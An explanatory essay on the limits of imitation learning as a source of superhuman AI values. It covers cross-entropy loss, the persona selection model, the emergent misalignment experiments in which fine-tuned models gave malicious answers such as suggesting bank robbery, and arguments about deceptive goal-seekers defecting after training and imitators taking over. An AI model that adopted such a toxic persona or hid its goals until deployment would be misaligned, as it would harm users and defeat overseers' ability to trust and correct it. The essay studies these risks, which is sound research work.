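# Limits of imitating human data as a source of values beyond human level

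## What imitation training aims at, and why fluency is the easy case

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far. Developers adjust the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit a very large collection of writing, most of it by people. Models trained this way write grammatical, idiomatic prose in many languages, although nobody gave them the rules of grammar.

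Some researchers hope that imitation training can teach a program values as it taught grammar. Human writing is full of advice, apology, moral argument and stories of people acting well or badly, so a program trained on it might also pick up a sense of how to act. But the writing records how people behave, flaws included, so it may be a poor guide where ordinary human conduct is not good enough. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* presents this dispute as a dialogue between two invented characters, Simplicia and Doomimir. Simplicia observes that almost no possible computer program speaks fluent English, yet training found one that does. She sees no theoretical barrier to training also finding one that makes friendly and moral decisions. Doomimir answers that being nice is not the optimal strategy for doing well in training. Which of them is right depends on what the training procedure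 scores.

The procedure is a form of imitation learning, which trains a system to reproduce what people did or wrote in given circumstances. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines it as learning a rule for acting from data supplied by one or more proficient agents, known as the expert. Each recorded example is called a demonstration. Behavioural cloning, the simplest version, treats each demonstration as a question with its answer and trains the learner to reproduce the answers. For a language model, the question is the text so far and the answer is the next word.

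Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that imitation learning is not generally designed to produce a learner that outperforms the expert, and the exceptions they list rely on some additional mechanism. In their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain that the method needs no explicit score for success because it assumes that the expert's behaviour is optimal, or at least good. That assumption is reasonable for a skilled operator guiding a robot arm, but a language model imitates a great many writers, and nobody has certified them as experts.

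### The best possible score

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses the example "The food was", after which a model might put high probability on "delicious", "expensive" and "bland". If the training document continues with "bland", the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61. The training software shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then moves on to other passages. The average penalty is called the next-token loss, or cross-entropy.

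One might expect the best possible average to be zero. It is higher than that, because people do not all continue a sentence in the same way, and no predictor can foresee which of them wrote the page. The expected loss is a sum of two terms:

Loss = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

Here p is the distribution of human text, the true probabilities with which writers continue each passage, and q is the model's distribution. The first term, H(p), is the entropy of the text. It is the average of log(1/p) and measures how unpredictable the writing is in itself. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p/q) over human text. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p.

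Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) used this sum to interpret their measurements at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. As they enlarged models of images, video and other data, the loss fell along a smooth curve towards a constant. They took the constant to be the entropy of the data and the shrinking remainder to be the divergence. This interpretation assumes, as they state, that an infinitely large model with unlimited data could match the data distribution exactly.

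*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes the entropy as a property of the text, not of the model. Training therefore cannot change the entropy and can reduce only the divergence, which is lowest when the model exactly copies the distribution of human text. That copy is the target of next-token training in the strict sense, because it achieves the best value of the objective. An author wiser than anyone in the collection would write differently and therefore get a worse score.

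It is hard to establish how close present models come to the target. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss on a given word does not show how much of it is entropy and how much is the model's shortfall; separating the two requires asking people how they would continue the text. Henighan and colleagues could not obtain a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language from the largest models of 2020. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) uses the lowest loss among many models, about 0.71 bits per byte of text, as a stand-in for that entropy. This figure is an upper bound that treats the best available model as perfect, so it cannot be used to measure how far that model is from the target.

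### Fluency

A sentence is fluent English if it is the kind of sentence that writers of English produce. Individual writers make slips, but writers as a whole can hardly be wrong about fluency, because their usage defines it. Fluency is therefore a property of the distribution p itself. Almost every sentence in the collection demonstrates it, and departing from it increases a model's divergence from p. Developers can also check fluency easily, without a panel of judges, by keeping some pages out of the training collection and measuring the loss on them. If the model puts high probability on those pages, it has learned how people write.

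Imitation is imperfect even for fluency. Psychologists have long asked people to complete an unfinished sentence with a word, and they call the share of people who supply a given word its cloze probability. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compares these shares with the predictions of the Pythia models, a family of openly available language models. The match can be impressive, and the version with 2.8 billion parameters came closest, but the models still give some words too much probability and others too little. These errors are easy to detect because people's answers are the standard, and anyone can collect more of them.

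Imitation training targets truth less directly than fluency. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) contrast a misspelt greeting ("Greatings. How kan eye help?") with a wrong birthday for an obscure person. Language models rarely misspell words, because spelling patterns recur throughout the training text, but no pattern in the text lets a model work out a stranger's birthday. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on such errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model fresh from next-token training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound applies to calibrated models, which roughly means models whose stated probabilities match actual frequencies, and they show that the next-token loss pushes models towards calibration. They also assume error-free training text, whereas real training text contains many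 errors that models can reproduce.

### The dilemma with a 70/30 split

The connection to the loss is looser still for goodness. Suppose many writers describe the same dilemma. A close friend has padded an expenses claim, and the writer can either confront the friend (A) or keep quiet (B). The writer chooses A in 70% of the passages and B in 30%. Assume that A is right. The expected loss on the choice for four possible models is as follows.

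| Probability on A | Probability on B | Loss (nats) | Excess over the best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30% | 0.611 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 99% | 1% | 1.389 | 0.778 |
| 1% | 99% | 3.227 | 2.616 |

The first figure is 0.7 × 0.357 + 0.3 × 1.204, and all of it is entropy. The third is 0.7 × 0.010 + 0.3 × 4.605. A model that nearly always chooses A has a slightly lower loss on each passage where the writer did the same, but a loss of 4.605 nats on each passage where the writer kept quiet. Its average loss is more than twice that of the model that matches how often writers made each choice, and is also higher than that of a coin flip. The calculation doesn't depend on A being right, so every number in the table would be the same if B had been the right choice.

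Each passage contains one choice rather than a 70/30 split. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis call this a hard label, as when a driver at a crossroads turns right, in contrast to the soft label "80% right, 20% left". The split arises because the loss averages over all the writers, and the best single prediction for the whole group is the proportion who make each choice.

A developer could try to avoid this result in two ways, but neither settles the matter. The first is to have the system always output its likeliest answer, which turns 70% into 100%. This entrenches the majority's mistake unless the majority is right. The second is to change the preceding text, since the split depends on it. If the passage opens by describing a scrupulous narrator, perhaps 95% of such narrators confront the friend, and a model that copies human text exactly will reproduce that figure too. This is why the idea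 of a persona, a character that a model can simulate, matters so much to those who think human data can supply the target. But the loss still rewards an accurate portrait of scrupulous narrators as people write them, including any blind spot those narrators share.

Researchers do score models against real splits of this kind. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses moral dilemmas in which many people judged an action acceptable or unacceptable. It poses each dilemma to a language model once for every human verdict, and the score is the absolute difference between the human and model shares of "acceptable" answers. If 70% of people judged the action acceptable, a model that answers "acceptable" 70% of the time gets a perfect score of 0, and one that does so 99% of the time scores 0.29. This is a sensible way to measure whether a model represents the range of human opinion, but like the training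 loss, it doesn't measure whether the model's answers are right, because it only compares them with what people said.

### Three meanings of "beyond human level"

Whether that indifference matters depends on what we want from the system. For values, "beyond human level" can mean at least three things, and the training text relates differently to each.

It can mean conduct steadier than people's usual conduct. A nurse who believes in being patient with frightened patients manages it in the first hour of a shift and snaps at someone in the eleventh. A system that stayed patient for all twelve hours would behave better than the nurse by the nurse's own standard. Human text contains plenty of examples of patience, but as in the 70/30 case, the loss trains the system to show patience only as often as people do.

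It can also mean judgement better than any person's. For example, two sisters might quarrel over their late mother's house, and a system might propose a settlement that both come to recognise as fairer than anything their relatives, their lawyers or the best mediator in the country would have thought of. Nobody in the training collection writes this answer, C, so any probability that a model puts on it raises the model's loss. If the model in the earlier example gave C 10% and divided the rest 63 to 27, its loss would rise from 0.611 to 0.716, however good C might be.

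In its third meaning, the phrase refers to sound decisions in situations that no person has faced. Doctors met such a situation when machines first kept a patient's heart and lungs working after the brain had stopped functioning, and they had to decide without precedent whether the patient was dead. The loss is an average over existing passages, so a situation that occurs in none of them doesn't affect it. Two models could act in opposite ways in that situation and have the same loss. An imitator's behaviour there depends on how it generalises from other cases, which is a separate problem from what its objective rewards.

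Evidence about one of these is weak evidence about the others. A system could always be patient and still be unable to help the two sisters.

### From base model to assistant

Everything so far concerns the base model, a language model trained only to predict text. A base model can already serve as a crude assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the traditional method. A developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, puts exemplary conversations in front (fourteen, in one early case), and lets the model continue the assistant's part. The model is still only predicting text, and the opening the developer chose makes helpful replies the likely continuation.

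In post-training, developers adjust the parameters again, on dialogues, so that the replies better fit the developers' preferences. Part of post-training can be more imitation, on examples chosen for quality. Another part is reinforcement learning. As Gammelli and colleagues describe it, the system tries out actions, each attempt receives a score, and the update raises the probability of the actions that led to high scores and lowers that of the others. This can make a behaviour more likely whether or not a human ever behaved that way.

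This changes the target. In the dilemma of the padded expenses claim, if confronting the friend (A) scores 1 and keeping quiet scores 0, the model that copies the crowd averages 0.70 and the model that nearly always chooses A averages 0.99, which reverses the order in the table. But somebody had to know that A deserved the 1. In practice the scores come from human raters, from another language model that applies a list of written principles, or, for problems in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. No such check exists for the padded expenses claim. When values are at issue, the scores still depend on human judgement, with whatever faults it has.

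ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the other leading systems of 2026 have all gone through post-training, so none of them is a pure imitator. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested how well various models predicted each of about 26 million responses from 208,021 participants in psychological experiments, using the same kind of logarithmic penalty as next-token training. Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average gaps are small, with standardised effect sizes (differences in units of the typical spread) of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason step by step. But they have grown, within one model family from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The gap was among the widest on reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that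 base models capture human heuristics and biases, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them. All the models compared have public parameters, so the size of the effect in the leading commercial systems is unknown.

Kalai and colleagues point to a related change in GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Its probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, as one would expect after training on an objective other than the next-token loss.

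Imitation contributes a lot to a system that further training has reshaped, at least in small models and when measured by computing effort. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) works out how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between text prediction and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% in models with 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. This suggests that the imitated share shrinks as models grow, though leading systems are far larger and the trend may not continue in a straight line.

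Effort is a crude measure, however, because a little further training could in principle replace much of what came before. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the models' internal activity instead. Moral foundations theory, a proposal from psychology, sorts moral concerns into five kinds, such as care and fairness. All five appear as separate directions in the internal activity of base models, so text prediction alone was enough to produce them. Post-training then strengthened or weakened particular directions, with effects that varied by model family, but it did not create the structure. This is evidence that models learn moral distinctions through imitation. But a model, like a person, can represent fairness internally and still act unfairly.

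Imitation training may also be the source of some less welcome behavior. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) compares how the model OLMo-3 judges a course of action with what it chooses when the prompt casts it as the one acting. Over 359 scenarios, the base model put more probability on the violating option when acting than when judging, by 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was still 0.024 when the pressure was removed from the scenarios. The gap survived post-training, and the stage that trains on preferences between answers made the model lean slightly further towards the advantageous option even when nothing was at stake. The base model's figures are tentative because it can only complete plain text, and testing in that format gives misleading results for chat models. If the figures hold up, the gap between judging and acting was already present when imitation training ended.

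## The view that human data can supply the target

Optimists about human data argue that if imitation alone gives a base model its moral distinctions, developers may only need to bring them out. They grant that a pure predictor copies bad conduct along with good. But they think a model that predicts human writing well has learned what people value in enough detail to be useful, and they point to other messy subjects that machines have learned from examples.

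### The argument from faces

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival), compares values with faces. She was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who had argued that leaving a single component such as boredom out of a description of human values could ruin the future it led to. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks human, yet programs that learn from photographs reliably produce noses. On a website of computer-generated portraits, she found almost no face with anything blatantly wrong. An adult listing human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, but a system that learns from examples doesn't need such a list.

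Grace uses d for the distance between human values and the values a system acquires when developers train it to have human-like goals. She gives two reasons to expect d to be small. More data shrinks it, and people also learn many of their values from examples, so the differences between people may be of similar size. But if a system develops its own goals and pretends to have the intended ones, she says d could be anything. Otherwise, she finds it plausible that a system that learned her values as well as present systems learn faces would carry them out better than she does. This claim concerns steadier conduct, the first of the three meanings of "beyond human level".

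Critics reply that generating a face and acting on values are different operations. The portrait program draws a sample, turning random numbers into a picture that could pass for one of the photographs. A system that uses values to choose a plan may instead score many plans and take the highest-scoring one. The equivalent for faces would be to search for the image that a face-recognition network scores as most face-like. Early programs that maximised such scores produced dreamlike, distorted images that nobody would mistake for photographs.

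Suppose a system has learned to score plans, and it mistakenly scores one plan in a million higher than any good plan. If it draws a single plan at random, its chance of picking a mistaken one is one in a million. If it compares ten million plans and picks the one with the highest score, that chance is above 99.99%. The scorer is equally accurate in both cases, but choosing the highest score favors the plans it has overrated.

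Defenders answer that a system need not search in this way. Many image generators combine a model of realistic pictures with a score for how well a picture matches the user's request, and the model keeps the pursuit of a high score from producing nonsense. A planner could likewise stay close to plans that people might plausibly make. But the closer it stays to typical human plans, the less room it has to find one better than people would have found.

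The comparison has another weakness. People recognise faces almost without error, so a trainer can catch nearly every bad portrait, and a bad portrait does little harm. People are much worse at telling a good plan from one that merely looks good. Grace's argument is therefore good evidence that a network can learn a complicated human concept from examples, but much weaker evidence that the learned concept will stay accurate when a system searches hard for options that score well on it.

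### English, arithmetic and dense supervision

In Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia remarks that almost no possible program speaks English, as part of a longer argument about how far training data can narrow down the result. She is opposing a counting argument, which holds that training is very unlikely to find a friendly goal because a powerful system could have astronomically many goals and hardly any of them are friendly. She replies that a similar count would imply that neural networks never learn anything general, when in fact they do.

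Her example is modular arithmetic, which is addition on a clock face. On a twelve-hour clock, four hours after ten is two. A clock with 97 hours gives 9,409 possible sums, and a small network can be trained on half of them. In experiments of this kind, the network learns to answer the sums that the researchers held back, although the number of ways to fill in that half has more than 9,000 digits and only one of them is correct.

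Researchers have also worked out how such networks do the addition. One kind places the numbers around a circle and uses trigonometry to add the angles, like counting forward on a clock. A slightly different kind takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a clock face, the midpoints of 2 and 4, of 1 and 5, and of 8 and 10 all fall on the line from 3 to 9, and each pair adds up to 6 on the clock, so the network can read the answer from the line. Both networks give the same answers, so the data determined the answers but not the method. Simplicia accepts this because she only needs a system that computes nice behaviour. Doomimir objects, comparing such a system to a sober actress playing a drunk.

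He also doubts that messier tasks have a single solution for training to find. Simplicia points to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The programs word2vec and FastText, trained on different text, produce lists that look completely different. But when each word is described by its similarity to a shared set of reference words, the two programs' descriptions nearly match. Ordinary usage seems to determine how words relate to each other in meaning, whichever program does the learning.

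The sequel, *The Standard Analogy*, takes up the main counterexample, human evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but it produced people who care about sex, sugar and fun and hardly ever think about the frequency of their genes. Doomimir argues that developers should likewise expect training on one goal to produce systems with other goals. Simplicia replies that selection gave very sparse feedback, based only on which genes spread, whereas a developer can supply billions of examples of the right output for a given input. In Simplicia's view, this dense supervision makes surprising drives much less likely.

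Doomimir's fuller reply grants part of this. Suppose someone searches through all programs, shortest first, for one that does modular arithmetic correctly on every input up to a googol (10^100). Doomimir expects the program they find to work on larger inputs too. But that prediction is specific to the training data, test data and search method, and changing any of them requires a new argument. In evolution, the search method was mutation and selection, the training took place in the ancestral environment, the test was the modern world, and the result did not carry over.

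Simplicia accepts the principle but is more hopeful, because she thinks people who understand the three ingredients can choose them well. Breeders who selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop got aggressive birds that made their neighbours less productive. She argues that a breeder who had thought about what the selection rewarded would not have been surprised. She makes the same point about a game-playing program whose training levels always had a coin at the right-hand edge. It learned to run right, and still did so when the coin was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to correct this. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted that failure before seeing it, since there may be no second attempt with a powerful enough system.

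The optimist can claim less about values than the arithmetic example suggests. Researchers can check the withheld sums because the correct answers are known, but nobody has an answer key for situations that no person has faced, so developers cannot confirm that the learned rule extends to them correctly. The detail in dense supervision is also about what people write, so a billion more passages about the padded expenses claim would make the 70% more precise without moving it towards 100%.

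### Judgements in the text

The expenses example treated each passage as a record of what a writer did, but real writing about such a dilemma also includes judgments about what is right. A writer who kept quiet may admit years later that she is ashamed of it. Her brother may tell her that she was right, and a newspaper columnist may explain why loyalty to a friend does not extend to helping him steal. A language model has to predict these passages too.

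This kind of prediction requires some grasp of motives. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story completed by the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story, they argue, a model must represent what Linda and David believe and want, and what the story's author is doing. If the next line were a friend's opinion of David, the model would also have to predict that most people would think he had behaved badly.

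So human text shows both how often people act as David did and what people think of acting that way. Those judgments could serve as a stricter standard than ordinary conduct, like the nurse's own belief in patience. OLMo-3's gap between judging and acting is some evidence that models learn the two separately.

The standard is still human. Writers once praised men for fighting duels, and a model trained only on those writers would learn to predict praise for duelling. A developer must also find a way to make an assistant act on the better judgements in its training text rather than on the more common habits.

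### The persona selection model

One proposed way to get the target from human data is to pick the right character. Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, call their account the persona selection model and credit earlier writers with its main ideas. They claim that text prediction teaches a model to simulate many personas, including real people, fictional characters and the AI systems of science fiction. Post-training, they say, then refines one of these personas, which they call the Assistant, and its traits largely determine how the finished model behaves.

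More formally, the base model has a probability distribution over personas that the Assistant might be. Each training dialogue is evidence that shifts probability toward personas likely to have given the trained reply and away from those likely to have answered differently. The table applies this rule to three possible characters, with invented numbers. Suppose a competent and honest programmer leaves an unannounced security flaw in requested code 1% of the time, a careless one 20% and a malicious one 60%. The training examples all contain such flaws.

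| Character | Before training | After one example | After three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and honest | 95% | 40% | 0.04% |
| Careless | 4% | 34% | 13% |
| Malicious | 1% | 26% | 87% |

Each entry is the previous probability multiplied by the chance that the character would write the flaw, then rescaled so that the column adds up to 100%. A character that began as a remote possibility soon dominates. The model takes on that character's other traits too, so it may start to answer questions about politics or medicine maliciously.

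Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain several odd experimental results. Researchers trained one model to use archaic names for birds, and it answered other questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century, stating that the United States had 38 states. They trained another to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, and it behaved like the evil one of the first when told that the year was 1984. A third model, trained on many statements that an assistant named Pangolin replies in German, did so when asked to respond as Pangolin, although its training included no demonstrations of this. Each behaviour is what one would expect from the sort of character that the training data suggested.

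Inoculation prompting is a sharper test, in which researchers keep the flawed code but change the request so that the user explicitly asks for insecure code. An honest programmer would now write the flaw about as readily as a malicious one, so the example is weak evidence about character, and the first column of the table should hardly change. The models do stay broadly well behaved. It would be hard to explain this result from the trained outputs alone, since they are essentially the same with either request.

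Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant is a single coherent character, that personas account for everything an assistant does, or that post-training teaches nothing new. They also think the strictest version of their view, that post-training only updates probabilities, is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

If this model is broadly right, developers do not have to define goodness. They need to supply enough evidence to single out a good character, and that character's conduct in other situations comes from what the language model has learned about people. This is an attractive answer to the 70/30 problem. But *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) notes that on this view post-training builds the assistant from fragments of many speakers, so the result might be a patchwork with values its developers never intended.

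### Emergent misalignment

The most striking evidence from generalisation began with a 2025 experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further, on a small set of 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a reply that contained a security vulnerability. The resulting model wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This spread of bad behaviour from narrow training to unrelated subjects is called emergent misalignment.

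Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 requests, with correct answers, obviously wrong answers and subtly wrong answers. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

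Training on wrong answers produced broad misalignment in every subject, and training on correct answers did not. After training on bad advice about cars, for example, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones. This fits the persona account, since a plausible falsehood is better evidence of an intent to mislead than an absurd one. But the difference may instead come from the scoring, which excluded satirical replies, because models trained on absurd answers gave more of them.

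The effect also appeared when Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than a written reply, so they suggest that training may be drawing on something the model already represents. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the written reasoning of some of the retrained models.

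To look for that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into separate features. From 2.1 million features, they picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen after the harmful training, then narrowed these to the ten that most strongly controlled the behaviour. They named the strongest the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity reduced the misbehaviour. According to Marks and colleagues, the feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training text.

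Optimists are encouraged that Wang and colleagues used only 200 harmless examples to completely suppress the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. If bad traits come in a bundle, good ones may too, and a developer could recover the whole bundle from a small sample. Evidence about when these bundles form also supports the idea that they come from imitation. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines 17 successive snapshots of OLMo-3 during its text-prediction stage and finds that directions in the model's internal activity corresponding to personas appear early and stay stable.

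The link to human writing is less direct than this suggests, however. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the origin of such features in four openly available models. They found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency, as the persona account predicts. But while fine-tuning a model on artificial requests and replies made from this material reliably made it misaligned, fine-tuning on the stories themselves did not.

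One possible explanation is that a story about a villain is much weaker evidence about the Assistant than a villainous reply in the Assistant's place. *Story Imprinting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on third-person stories about human characters could be enough to pass their traits to the Assistant, even a habit of talking about crows that the stories gave to helpful, friendly characters. According to the paper's title, the effect comes from characters whom assistants resemble, which might explain why stories about villains transfer so poorly. Together, the two results suggest that the influence of human stories depends on whether the model connects the character with the Assistant.

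Emergent misalignment is good evidence that models learn which traits people expect to find together. It doesn't show that the set of good traits includes better judgement than people have. The set may also lack some useful traits. Marks and colleagues mention comfort with being switched off and the ability to coordinate with many copies of oneself, which few fictional characters have had any reason to display. They propose adding new stories about admirable AI systems to the training text, so developers would supply the target for these traits themselves. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) grants that helpfulness and harmlessness are real features of the characters a model can simulate, but doubts that this is a sound basis for planning the safety of much more capable systems.

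### Imitation and extinction

A more modest case for human data is that imitators would be safe, whether or not they would be wise. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argue that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would be very unlikely to cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept its extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a human. Better training makes an imitator harder to distinguish from a person, so it should make this outcome less likely.

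Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper answers objections. One, which they attribute to David Krueger, is that "achieve this goal optimally" is often a simpler idea than "achieve this goal as a human would", so an imitator might settle on the simpler idea. The optimal way to achieve almost anything could begin with seizing control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that even the most painstaking human effort is easy to distinguish from such a plan. For example, people who spend hours on the wording of a paper do not first take over the world to make sure it is accepted. A model that predicted optimal behaviour would therefore fit the human data badly, and training would correct it.

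Another objection, from Yudkowsky, is that good prediction may require a component that decides where the system directs its attention, and that this component might seize outside resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter answer that the component's choices have only ever affected the calculation it is part of. They argue that it would probably learn the simplest account of its situation, in which its actions have no effects beyond that calculation, and so would have no reason to plan for any. They offer similar replies to the worry that a hidden goal-seeker might behave well during training and defect later, though they acknowledge that one of these replies is not conclusive.

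Cohen and Hutter's conclusion covers only systems that imitate, and they say that other types of AI do worry them. The leading assistants are not pure imitators, so the argument does not directly apply to them. Avoiding extinction is also a low standard. A faithful imitator of people who have waged wars of conquest or run death camps would still pass Cohen and Hutter's test. An accurate imitator might also run much faster than a person, or in a million copies at once, a position no human has ever been in. Even if each of its decisions were typical of humans, together they could add up to something no human has done.

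Even where the argument succeeds, it shows that a system would be safe in the way a human is, not that it would have superhuman judgement. Superhuman judgement is harder to get from human text, as one of Cohen and Hutter's own replies shows. They consider a language model that comes to treat its output as a story about a superintelligence taking over the world. They argue that the story would be harmless because its human author does not know how to take over the world and so cannot write a plan that would work. The same reasoning applies to wisdom. A novelist can describe a character as the world's greatest mediator, but the character can only propose settlements that the novelist was able to think of.

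## The view that imitation yields conduct, not values

Some critics say that a record of human conduct only teaches a system to produce more of the same conduct, without giving it the values it would need to tell good conduct from bad. They consider this a more basic problem with imitation than the limits of what writers can think of. They argue that facts about what people do don't establish what anyone should do, that a program can predict what a good person will do without sharing that person's aims, and that any pattern of behaviour is consistent with many different aims, including opposite ones.

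### From "is" to "ought"

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, illustrate the mistake with the argument that few people are honest and therefore dishonesty is ethical. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premise contains nothing about right and wrong.

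Kim and colleagues think the problem is easy to miss because "values" can mean either what people care about, which an observer can discover by watching them, or ethical principles, which no amount of watching can justify.

In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Kim and colleagues reject as plainly unacceptable the obvious repair of adding a premise such as "machines ought to have our values". Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practised slavery and approved of it. A developer who keeps such behaviour out of the training data is using their own principles to determine what the machine learns, and those principles need a defence.

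They give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned to converse from Twitter users. When some users posted racist and misogynistic remarks, Tay did the same, and Microsoft shut it down. A robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians behaved better because those pedestrians kept to the right, but it might have learned to jostle people on a crowded New York street.

A harder case is the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Researchers used the answers to estimate how strongly people in each region preferred saving, for example, a young person over an old one. These estimates are legitimate as a description of opinion, but if people in some region cared less about an ethnic minority, a car built to match their preferences would give that minority's lives less weight. Kim and colleagues argue that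 leaving ethnicity out of the dilemmas, as the designers did, is an ethical choice that also makes the description of the culture less accurate.

Asking experts doesn't solve the problem either. One team trained a system on the intuitions of professional ethicists, but ethicists disagree with each other, and their intuitions differ little from other people's. Kim and colleagues prefer to start from principles justified independently of human data and use observation to apply them. For instance, a principle of respect for autonomy might forbid treating a patient against her will, and a machine would need to learn what she wants from her words and behaviour.

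The is-ought argument is about justification, so it does not predict how a trained system will behave. A child raised among honest people may become honest without deducing that honesty is right, and the same could be true of a neural network. The argument does imply that matching human text is not enough to justify a model's answer.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that post-training doesn't close the gap between conduct and values. A rater who prefers one answer to another may be expressing a deep conviction, following the crowd, misreading the answers or trying to influence future models, and the recorded choice is the same in each case. Some researchers assume that each person has a utility function, a single scale that ranks all outcomes, and use the data only to estimate it. Spizzirri objects that this assumption is itself a claim about values. He also thinks it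 is false, following the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure.

He adds that a widely used system changes the circumstances for which its developers chose its values. For example, developers might train an assistant to get a user's explicit approval before it acts. If the user comes to trust the assistant like a friend, she may approve things she would once have refused. The assistant would still be following the rule, but the rule would no longer protect her independence. Spizzirri attributes the trap to what he calls closure, the point at which a system's values stop changing in response to the people and events they affect.

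Moral realists believe in objective moral facts, which rich enough data might in principle track. Spizzirri replies that realists disagree about what those facts are, and that nobody could tell when the data had tracked them correctly. He takes retraining on fresh data more seriously, but says that each round only replaces one fixed target with a newer one. He would prefer systems whose values develop through continuing involvement with people, but concedes that this would not solve Hume's problem and that such values might drift in harmful directions. He concludes only that fixed values alone are not enough for highly autonomous systems, though present methods do make models more helpful and honest.

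Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, gives a different response. He says the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to prove which morality is correct. Human data can help show what people would endorse. The premise that their endorsement matters still comes from outside the data, but it is much easier to defend than the premise that machines should copy whatever people do.

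### The actress and the bar

Even if developers chose the right conduct for a system to imitate, it might learn the conduct without the aims behind it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue this in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict what each drunk in a particular bar will say. She doesn't get drunk by doing this, and being drunk would make her predictions worse, because she might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments would favour sobriety. They think a language model is in a similar position, because predicting many different people takes different machinery from being one of them.

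People often predict what an angry friend will do by letting themselves feel some of the anger. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this works because human brains share a basic structure, which a language model lacks. They admit that an AI trained only on the kindest things people have written might make them cry, but insist that "it wouldn't be real".

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, Simplicia objects that, by this reasoning, the networks that learned clock arithmetic would not really be doing arithmetic. Doomimir replies that arithmetic is just knowing how to get the answers, whereas someone can know exactly how nice people behave without being nice. Simplicia doesn't mind if the model is only acting nice, as long as it keeps doing so.

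Doomimir doubts that she will. A borrower who returns five dollars may be honest, or he may be a con man hoping for a bigger loan. Likewise, a system's good behaviour under the conditions in which developers trained and tested it doesn't show how it will behave under others.

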